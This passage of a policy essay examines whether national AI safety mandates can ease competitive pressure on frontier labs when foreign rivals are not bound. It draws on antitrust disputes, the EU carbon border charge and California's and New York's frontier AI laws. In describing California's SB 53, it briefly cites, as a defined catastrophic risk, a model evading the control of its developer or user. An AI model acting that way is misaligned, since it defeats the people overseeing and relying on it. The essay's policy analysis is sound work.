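# Whether national AI mandates can relieve competitive pressure when foreign developers are not bound

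## Why firms say they cannot hold back alone, and what a foreign rival changes

A national AI mandate is one country's law imposing a safety duty on companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence. It may require them to publish test results, pay for outside audits, wait before releasing a model or stop training beyond some level of capability. Most proposals aim at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies, which American law only partly covers. Supporters say a mandate would let companies be careful without losing business to one another. Opponents usually object that the companies would lose business to foreign competitors instead.

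### The cost of going first

Supporters of national mandates argue that competition for customers, capital and staff does more than corporate law to stop AI companies from holding back. Many people blame the law because they believe it obliges managers to put profit first. Suppose a company delays a finished model by three months for extra safety tests. Customers who want the best model subscribe to a competitor's. Investors see the lost revenue and put their next billion elsewhere, so the company can buy fewer chips for its next model. Researchers who hold shares, or who want to work on the strongest systems, start taking calls from recruiters. A chief executive who sincerely wants the delay can foresee all of this, and can also foresee that the delay would achieve little because the competitor's less tested model is on sale anyway, so the company releases its model on schedule.

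The antitrust researcher Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to the money at stake, citing valuations in the billions and ever larger pay packages. He adopts Amanda Askell and colleagues' view that companies face a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting.

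Suppose a precaution is worth *v* to the company that takes it, costs *c* directly, and loses the company *d* in business to competitors who skip it. The company gains by acting alone only if *v* > *c* + *d*. A level-playing-field mandate, which puts the same safety duty on every competing firm within a government's reach, removes *d* if all the competitors are within that reach. A company whose *v* lies between *c* and *c* + *d* will therefore decline to act alone but welcome the mandate. For other companies, *v* may be smaller than *c*, because much of the harm from a reckless release falls on outsiders. The mandate then forces them to take a precaution they would skip even if all their competitors took it.

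Most of the evidence that some companies are willing to accept rules comes from 2026, when their leaders began asking for them. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

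On 12 September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter.

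Endorsements like these are easy to make, and a market leader has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' cash tends to lead to bad outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, and they only loosely fit the claim that competition prevents firms from holding back alone. In late November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. No law required the delay, and no competitor matched it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training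 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argued that competition for staff can reward caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

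So firms have some room to delay, though perhaps not much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. A company's ability to tolerate a six-week delay at one stage of one model is weak evidence that it could tolerate a year's delay.

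### Why the companies did not simply agree

If no company can slow down much alone, they could all agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The features that would make a pause hold, such as commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* the Supreme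 Court refused to consider the engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

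Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that run them in federal court in northern California, for a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the executives' public replies to Amodei completed an illegal agreement to slow down, that the slowdown would give subscribers less for their money, and that the coordination began to form with the July statement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision, as Huamani notes, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A court would have to find an agreement in a handful of essays and social media posts, and it is far from obvious that they contain one. Still, the complaint could reasonably lead a company's lawyers to advise saying less in public.

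Officials were skeptical of the waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Others thought it unnecessary. The antitrust lawyer Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighed whether antitrust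 law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether agencies need to give clearer guidance.

The antitrust problem arises from voluntary agreements. Felstead observes that it would largely disappear if Congress ordered developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. A mandate is therefore the legally safest way for American companies to slow down together, but it does not bind companies outside Congress's authority.

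### Five ways for the business to leave

In the notation above, a national mandate removes only the part of *d* that goes to competitors it binds. A firm that holds back still loses business to foreign rivals. The companies concede this. Anthropic said, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a meaningful pause would require several laboratories near the frontier, "in multiple countries", to stop under the same conditions. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarised the July statement as a claim that competitive pressure keeps any company *or country* from slowing down alone. Competitive leakage is the shift of sales, development or technical lead to firms that a mandate does not bind. It occurs through five channels, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

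The most immediate pressure from a foreign rival is lost sales at home. A hospital in Ohio that finds American models late or expensive can subscribe to a Chinese one. The home government has strong power over this sale because it happens on its territory. It can put the same duty on both sellers through a market-access condition, which is a requirement a foreign firm must meet before it may sell in the country.

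Sales in third countries are harder to protect. American law can delay what an American company offers a bank in Brazil, but it can do little to restrict what a Chinese company offers the same bank. Congress could exempt exports from the delay, but American developers would then be selling abroad a model that the law still treats as too risky to sell at home.

Companies may also move development abroad, either by training their models in another country or by moving their headquarters there. How attractive this is depends on what triggers the duty. A company could avoid a duty triggered by training on American soil by training elsewhere, but a duty triggered by sales to American customers would still apply. Congress can also write the law to cover conduct outside American territory.

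Downloads are a separate channel because they may involve no sale. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them beyond the developer's control. A government can stop domestic cloud companies from hosting such a model or forbid its contractors to use it, but it can do very little about a copy on a private server. Withdrawing the model from its original site does not erase copies already downloaded.

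Finally, governments may refuse to pass a rule, or repeal one, for fear of falling behind. This can happen without any customer switching to a foreign rival, so the effect can be strong even where foreign developers put little commercial pressure on domestic firms. The fear is common among people who want regulation. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) is otherwise critical of him but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Bauschard objects that nobody specifies which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, or how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. If those questions have no good answers, legislators may give up rules to avoid a loss they have never measured.

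The remedies can increase the same fear on the other side. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A government that sees a slowdown plan as an attempt to hold it back has little reason to adopt a matching one.

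### When a rule slows one country more than another

An American rule slows American progress relative to the rest of the world only if several things are true at once.

A national rule gives foreign rivals an advantage only if it slows domestic developers. Strict limits on large training runs would slow them, but incident reports and clearer liability for harm hardly do. A rule that repeats what the leading laboratories already practise would not slow those laboratories either, and it would add little safety beyond binding less careful companies and stopping the leaders from backsliding.

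For foreign competition to be a problem, foreign developers must also be free of both the national rule and any similar rule from their own governments. Canada, for example, might well copy a reasonable American law if the US government pressed for it, and an international agreement would mostly remove the problem.

Slowing American AI development would also slow China's to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work. They can learn from research and models that American laboratories publish, and may steal what the laboratories keep secret. Export controls, stronger security and limits on publishing research or model weights would probably slow foreign developers more than American ones.

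A mandate's effect also depends on whether developers can practically move abroad to avoid it. Registering a company in another country is easy, but a frontier developer needs enormous data centres, and few countries have the power supply and space to build them at scale. Canada and Mexico are plausible candidates. Staff might not have to relocate, since some of the work can be done remotely. But if the new host adopts similar rules, or the old ones apply to sales in the United States, the company will still be bound after paying to move.

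### Which duties are exposed

Disclosure is the duty least exposed to foreign competition. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident takes some staff time and may reveal something useful to a competitor, but it doesn't delay the model's release or raise its price.

Most of the cost of testing is fixed, because the developer pays it once per model, however many people use the model. If the tests cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of that revenue on them. Serving one more customer costs the developer the same as before, so it has little reason to raise its price. For a start-up with $40 million in revenue, the same tests would consume half of it. A fixed cost is therefore more likely to push small developers out of the market than to send a large developer's customers abroad.

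Release delays are more dangerous to the firm because they change what customers can buy. Their effect depends on the lead, which is how far in time one country's best models are ahead of another's. A delay of fixed length shortens the commercial lead by a fixed amount, and the loss does not grow after that.

A cap on capability has no such limit. If home developers freeze at today's level and foreign developers continue, the foreign developers catch up after a period equal to the lead and then pull ahead. The lead lasts longer under a rule that only slows home developers. If the lead is *L* months and home developers advance at a fraction *r* of the foreign pace, it lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months, so a six-month lead at half the foreign pace lasts a year.

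Amodei's proposed waiting period falls between a delay and a cap. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future models. Because each model helps to build the next, the delays can accumulate. Lifland projects, with wide uncertainty, that the rule would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

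Supporters of slowing down disagree on this point. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, and so probably an international agreement. Both could be right about the precautions they have in mind, since the American advantage could be enough for a few months of testing but not for years of slowdown.

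### A two-month delay, worked through

A hypothetical case shows how delay and lead interact. A mandate makes home developers hold every release for two months. Models improve steadily, and without the mandate every company would sell each model the day it was ready.

On 1 September, then, customers can buy the model that the home laboratory finished on 1 July. A foreign rival six months behind is selling the equal of the home laboratory's 1 March model, so the home model is still four months ahead. A rival only one month behind is selling the equal of the home laboratory's 1 August model, which is a month ahead of anything the home laboratory may sell. Customers gain a better foreign model only when the delay is longer than the home laboratory's lead.

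A market-access condition changes the close race in the home market. If the foreign firm must also wait two months before selling there, the best model it can sell on 1 September is only as good as the home developer's model of 1 June, and the home developer is a month ahead again. In third countries, the foreign firm keeps its advantage unless the home developer is allowed to sell there without waiting.

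So far price has played no part. If the home developer charges $10 for a block of work and the rival, six months behind, charges $2, a customer will pay the extra $8 only when the home model's advantage is worth at least that much. The mandate cuts that advantage from six months to four.

| Value the customer puts on each month of progress | Home model's extra value before the mandate | Extra value after it | What the customer does |
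|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $6 | $4 | Buys the foreign model either way |
| $1.50 | $9 | $6 | Switches because of the mandate |
| $3.00 | $18 | $12 | Stays with the home model either way |

A six-month lead therefore does not fully protect the home developer against a two-month delay when the rival is much cheaper. Because of the mandate, the developer loses the customers who value a month of progress at between $1.33 and $2, even though the rival's model is still worse. With a price gap of 80 cents, it would instead lose those who value a month at between 13 and 20 cents, and there are probably few of them in most lines of business.

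The home developer would have lost the $1 customer on price even without a mandate, so that sale does not belong in the leakage rate, which is the rise in the regulated activity abroad divided by the fall at home. A company that blames the mandate for every customer who buys the cheap foreign model will overstate the damage.

If the cheap rival is only one month behind, the home developer does much worse. Before the mandate, it keeps only the customers who value a month of progress at more than $8. After the mandate, the foreign model is both better and cheaper, so customers stay only if they distrust the foreign supplier or find switching too much trouble.

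## How carbon pricing measures leakage and charges for it at the border

Climate policy offers the best-studied case of this problem. Since 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System has capped emissions from European power plants and factories. A plant must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and plants can trade allowances, which gives emissions a price. Steelmakers in China, India and Turkey paid no such price for most of that time, and European industry warned that production would move to those countries. Economists call the resulting shift in emissions carbon leakage. It does not help the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

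### Calculating the leakage rate

The economists Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, apply the leakage rate to emissions:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ fall in emissions at home

The leakage rate includes only changes that the policy causes, so it excludes the large growth in Chinese steel output after 2005 that came from China building cities.

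Suppose a carbon price cuts European steel emissions by 100 million tonnes. Of that cut, 80 million tonnes come from mills burning less coal per tonne of steel. The other 20 million come from mills losing orders to foreign plants, which emit 1.2 tonnes to fill those orders for every tonne the European mills would have emitted. Emissions abroad therefore rise by 24 million tonnes. The leakage rate, which is the rise abroad divided by the cut in Europe, is 24%, and world emissions still fall by 76 million tonnes. If the whole cut had come from lost orders, the leakage rate would have been 120% and the policy would have raised world emissions.

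Leakage can also happen without firms losing orders. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices for those fuels fall a little, and other countries burn more. A charge on imported steel doesn't prevent this.

### What the models predicted

Branger and Quirion gathered 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies published between 2004 and 2012. Most of the studies simulated the whole world economy with and without a carbon price in some group of countries. Without a charge on imports, the estimated leakage rates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With a border charge, they ranged from −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. A negative rate means that emissions also fall abroad.

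The gap between the two means is eight points, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. Holding the other assumptions constant, Branger and Quirion estimate that a border charge reduces leakage by six points. The charge reduced leakage in every matched pair of scenarios.

These leakage estimates come from models and depend heavily on the assumptions used. Without a border charge, they ranged from 2% to 41%. Estimates were higher when modellers assumed that buyers switch readily between domestic and foreign goods, and lower when more countries joined the policy. A regression on such assumptions explained only about half of the variation.

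A low leakage rate can also hide a serious loss for one industry. In the whole-economy models, energy-intensive industries mostly lost up to 3% of their output, while in models of individual sectors they lost 8% to 15%. A steel executive could be right to fear for the company even if most of the emissions cut survives.

### What researchers found afterwards

Studies of actual outcomes have found much less leakage. Branger and Quirion noted in 2013 that after-the-fact statistical studies had not yet found any evidence of it. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the best-known later test, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2021). They reasoned that multinationals should be the firms most prone to leakage, because a company with plants on several continents can shift work between them without building anything.

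Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of them subject to the EU system. They used data from the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects companies' emissions by region. If the carbon price were pushing production out of Europe, the regulated companies' emissions should have shifted to other regions. The researchers found no such shift, even towards countries with lax climate policies or among energy-intensive companies.

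The design can detect a company moving work from its German plant to its Indian one, but not a German company losing a customer to an Indian company with no European plants. It also cannot detect leakage through fuel prices, which would be spread over the whole world. For AI, losing customers is the more worrying case, since most of the fear is about Chinese competitors rather than American companies moving to China.

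The policy in these studies was also much milder than the ones in the models, because industrial plants received most of their allowances free. At a carbon price of €75, a mill that emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and receives 1.8 free allowances pays €15 per tonne of steel instead of €150. It still gains €75 for every tonne of emissions it avoids, because it can sell the spare allowance. But it has little reason to move abroad, especially since a plant that closed generally lost its future allowances.

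Carbon prices were also low. Allowances became almost worthless in 2007, recovered, and then traded below €10 for most of the years from 2012 to 2017. At €8, even a mill with no free allowances would have paid only €16 on a tonne of steel worth several hundred euros. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. Their result is good evidence that a government can impose a moderate cost alone, particularly if it cushions the firms most exposed to trade, but poor evidence about the effects of a severe cost.

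### How the EU charges imports

Free allowances become harder to defend as the carbon price rises, because they spare heavy industry most of the cost of its pollution. The EU is replacing them with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). According to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the charge covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. After a reporting-only phase from 2023 to 2025, it has applied to goods imported since 1 January 2026.

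The European importer owes the charge, not the foreign factory. Importers are exempt if they bring in less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, a threshold that the law firm CMS says is designed to keep 99% of the emissions within the system.

By 30 September each year, the importer declares the quantity of goods it imported the previous year, the emissions from making them, and the number of certificates it owes. Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The emissions figure can come from the foreign plant's records, which an accredited verifier must check. The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026) describes the guidance for those verifiers. An importer without good records must use the Commission's default values.

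Smith (2026), in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, gives the formula for steel, which amounts to:

charge per tonne of steel = (embedded emissions − benchmark × CBAM factor) × certificate price − carbon price already paid abroad

The benchmark is the emissions level that the EU uses to hand out free allowances, and the factor is the share of free allowances that remains. Subtracting the benchmark times the factor from the foreign mill's emissions gives its steel the same relief that a European mill still gets. ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets, reports a 2.5% cut in free allowances for 2026, which makes that year's factor 0.975. The factor reaches zero in 2034.

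Suppose a hypothetical steel import has embedded emissions of 2 tonnes and a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes. The importer pays for 2 − 1.4 × 0.975 = 0.635 tonnes, at the certificate price of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.

| Case | Deduction for carbon price paid abroad | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, no carbon price abroad | none | €47.85 |
| 2026, mill pays €10 on every tonne it emits | €20 | €27.85 |
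| 2026, same price, but 95% of the mill's allowances are free | €1 | €46.85 |
| 2034, no carbon price abroad, certificate price unchanged | none | €150.72 |

The third row is roughly how the EU will treat a foreign carbon market in which producers pay little. Rules published in November 2026 recognise systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, among others. But the importer can deduct only what the producer effectively paid, after free allowances, refunds and other compensation (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM* for the climate think tank Sandbag, therefore expects the discount for Chinese goods to be very small.

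Default values put the burden of proof on the seller. Smith reports that imports of one kind of Indian hot rolled coil would incur a charge of €254.13 a tonne in the first quarter under default values, equivalent to paying for about 3.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. With actual values, the charge might be as little as a fifth of that. A clean mill therefore has a strong reason to disclose its emissions data, and the EU does not need the power to force an inspection.

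### The first year, and two gaps

No importer has bought a certificate yet, because sales begin on 1 February 2027. Importers must surrender their certificates for 2026 by 30 September 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). They already know the price they will owe, which was almost unchanged in the second quarter and rose to €82.32 in the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). It is too early to measure whether the charge reduces leakage.

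A border charge on steel but not on things made of steel encourages companies to manufacture abroad and import the finished part. To address this, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the EU's charge to 417 more products with a high steel or aluminium content from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) puts the annual value of covered imports at €111 billion before the change and €265 billion after it. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The governments and parliament still have to adopt the deal formally.

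A second gap, which is harder to close, is that the charge covers goods entering the EU but not goods leaving it. When a German and a Turkish mill compete for a customer in Egypt, the German mill bears the full European carbon price and gets no refund at the border. That disadvantage grows as free allowances disappear. The journal version of Branger and Quirion's *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014) found that the two features of a border charge that reduced leakage most were export rebates and coverage of all sectors. The EU has adopted neither, partly because a rebate for exporters might count as an illegal subsidy under world trade rules.

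Foreign producers can also comply without becoming cleaner overall. Neder calculates that the covered exports, about 2.5 million tonnes, make up only 0.8% of China's flat steel production. One low-carbon plant at Zhanjiang, mixing its iron with scrap, could supply almost all of them. If China sent Europe steel with average emissions, the annual charge on all its covered goods would reach €1,385 million by 2034. Sending only the cleanest goods would cut the charge to €303 million, and exporters would be better off because European prices will have risen. The rest of China's mills could continue unchanged. European producers would face fairer competition at home, but emissions would fall much less than the import figures suggested.

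### The airlines that would not pay

The EU had tried once before to price emissions outside its territory, and that time it charged the foreign companies directly. From 1 January 2012, it required every airline using a European airport to surrender allowances. The rules counted emissions over the entire flight, as CaseBriefsCo's *Air Transport Association Of America v. Secretary Of State* notes, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London would owe allowances for fuel it burned over Nevada.

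American, Continental and United Airlines and their trade association challenged the law in London, and the English court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Air Transport Association of America and Others*, the court ruled for the EU on 21 December 2011. It reasoned that the law applied only to airlines that chose to land at or take off from a European airport, so the EU was regulating activity on its own territory. The same reasoning could support a safety duty on any foreign AI company that chooses to sell in a country.

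IATA (2011), the airlines' global trade body, responded the same day that success would depend on whether other countries found the plan legally and politically acceptable, and they did not. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders. That November, President Obama signed a law allowing the US transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply. Both governments objected less to the cost than to the EU setting the rules for flights that were mostly outside its airspace. Airlines would have received most of their allowances free, and the rest would have added a few euros to a ticket.

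In the same month, the Commission proposed suspending the rule for a year for flights to and from other continents, to give the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, time to agree on a global measure. The EU then repeatedly extended the suspension but kept the carbon price on flights within Europe.

The UN agency's members agreed in 2016 on CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation. Airlines buy credits from climate projects elsewhere to offset emissions above a baseline close to the 2019 level, but the scheme does not cap emissions. The credits have generally cost far less than EU allowances. Countries could choose whether to take part until 2027, and China did not join at the start. CORSIA is much weaker than the rule the EU had imposed, although it covers many more flights. The threat of the European rule probably helped produce CORSIA,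 since the agency had discussed aviation emissions for more than a decade without agreeing on a global measure.

The EU's carbon border charge is harder for foreign governments to defy than its earlier charge on airlines, because importers in the EU have to pay it. China could order Air China not to surrender allowances, but it cannot order a German steel importer not to buy certificates. India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the border charge as unilateral, and the dispute resurfaced at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, according to Alfonso Medinilla's chapter in the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Governments that cannot block the charge can still retaliate against European exports.

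### From steel to model weights

An AI service that a foreign company runs on its own servers is fairly similar to an import. It has a seller and paying customers, and often a local cloud company or reseller in between. A government could make that local company responsible for showing that the developer had tested the model. If the evidence was missing, the law could presume the model was dangerous, much as the EU assumes high emissions for imported steel that lacks emissions records. The law could also give credit for foreign safety rules, but only for tests the developer had carried out.

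A border charge is harder to apply to open-weight models than to steel. Customs officers can weigh steel when it arrives by ship or lorry, but a model's weights (its trained parameters) cross the border as a file, possibly with no importer to charge. Smuggling a tonne of steel evades the carbon charge on only that tonne, while a single downloaded copy of a model can be copied again without limit.

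A model's danger is also harder to measure than a mill's emissions. Emissions follow closely from the coal, gas and ore the mill uses, so a verifier can check them against meters and invoices. Nobody has a comparable unit for a model's danger. Regulators can count the computing power used in training, but two models trained with the same amount may carry very different risks. Test results depend on how hard the testers tried, and users can remove an open model's safeguards after testing. The Zhanjiang problem would also recur, because a developer could offer a carefully tested model in the regulated market and a less careful one everywhere else.

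The 14% average leakage rate from the carbon models is therefore a bad forecast for AI. It is probably too low for sales of models that are close substitutes, because a business can sometimes change its AI supplier by editing a few lines of code, whereas steel is costly to ship. The fuel-price effect also has a parallel in AI. If American developers bought fewer chips, more would be left for everyone else, unless export controls kept the chips from foreign rivals.

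More fundamentally, the leakage rate does not measure how far American developers are ahead. If a mandate halves the pace of American frontier development, and foreign developers train no extra models and win no extra customers in response, the leakage rate is zero. For a carbon price, that would be a complete success, but the American lead would still shrink every month. Conversely, if a foreign company took a large share of the market for cheap customer-service chatbots without getting nearer to the frontier, the leakage rate in sales would be high but the lead would not change.

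Carbon cuts are also still useful when some of the reduction leaks away, because emissions add up. If 14% of a cut leaks, 86% of the benefit remains. Some AI harms, such as fraud, may work the same way, since fewer unsafe models in use probably means fewer victims. But if the main danger is one developer losing control of one very capable system, making most of the industry careful may reduce the risk much less than proportionally. The reduction would depend on how careful the remaining developers are and how close they are to building such a system.

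## What American safety rules cost, set against the lead over China

How much a mandate helps foreign developers depends on how much it slows domestic developers and how large their lead was. Several writers have estimated both for the United States. Most start from state law, because Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

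### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

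The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

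A large developer must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

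These rules do not let California stop a release. The company chooses its own tests and decides what result would be too dangerous. The state can penalise the company for breaking its plan or lying about the plan, but has little power over a weak plan. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million.

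New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now close to a copy of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the $500 million threshold to match California's, according to the National Law Review. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats almost word for word SB 53's duties to publish a plan and a report on each model. The laws differ mainly in enforcement.

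| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
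| Regulator can add reporting duties | No | Yes |

New York is already preparing to enforce its law. The Department of Financial Services has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to police compliance. Federal law could still displace both states' rules. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in 2025, and a draft bill in Congress would override them, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

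### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

Neither law exempts foreign companies. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model and does not specify where that person must be. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), RAISE covers models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in New York. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large frontier developers from deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs. An American company could not escape these rules by training in Canada, and a large Chinese company selling a frontier model in New York would have to file the same paperwork as OpenAI.

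Some Chinese developers may fall outside the definitions anyway. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models generally use more, but a company that trains efficiently, or that trains on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), can come close to the frontier without exceeding the threshold. New York's law as first signed also covered distilled models, but the 2026 rewrite does not mention them.

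A Chinese or American start-up below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about its frontier models and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

Collecting from a foreign company would be harder still. New York can charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of costs. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that must register. A Chinese company with no American assets could ignore a much larger judgment. The EU's carbon border charge avoids this problem by billing the importer. New York's wording might allow a similar approach, because the penalty applies to "any person" who deploys or operates "a large frontier model" without a current filing, which might include an American cloud company hosting a Chinese model. But the duty to register falls on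 the developer, and the act never defines "large frontier model", so a court might well read the penalty narrowly.

### From a tenfold lead to 9.8

Scott Alexander made the best-known estimate of how much such laws set the United States back, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He measured the lead in computing power, or compute, and estimated that the United States had about ten times as much as China, which he thought was worth one to two years of progress.

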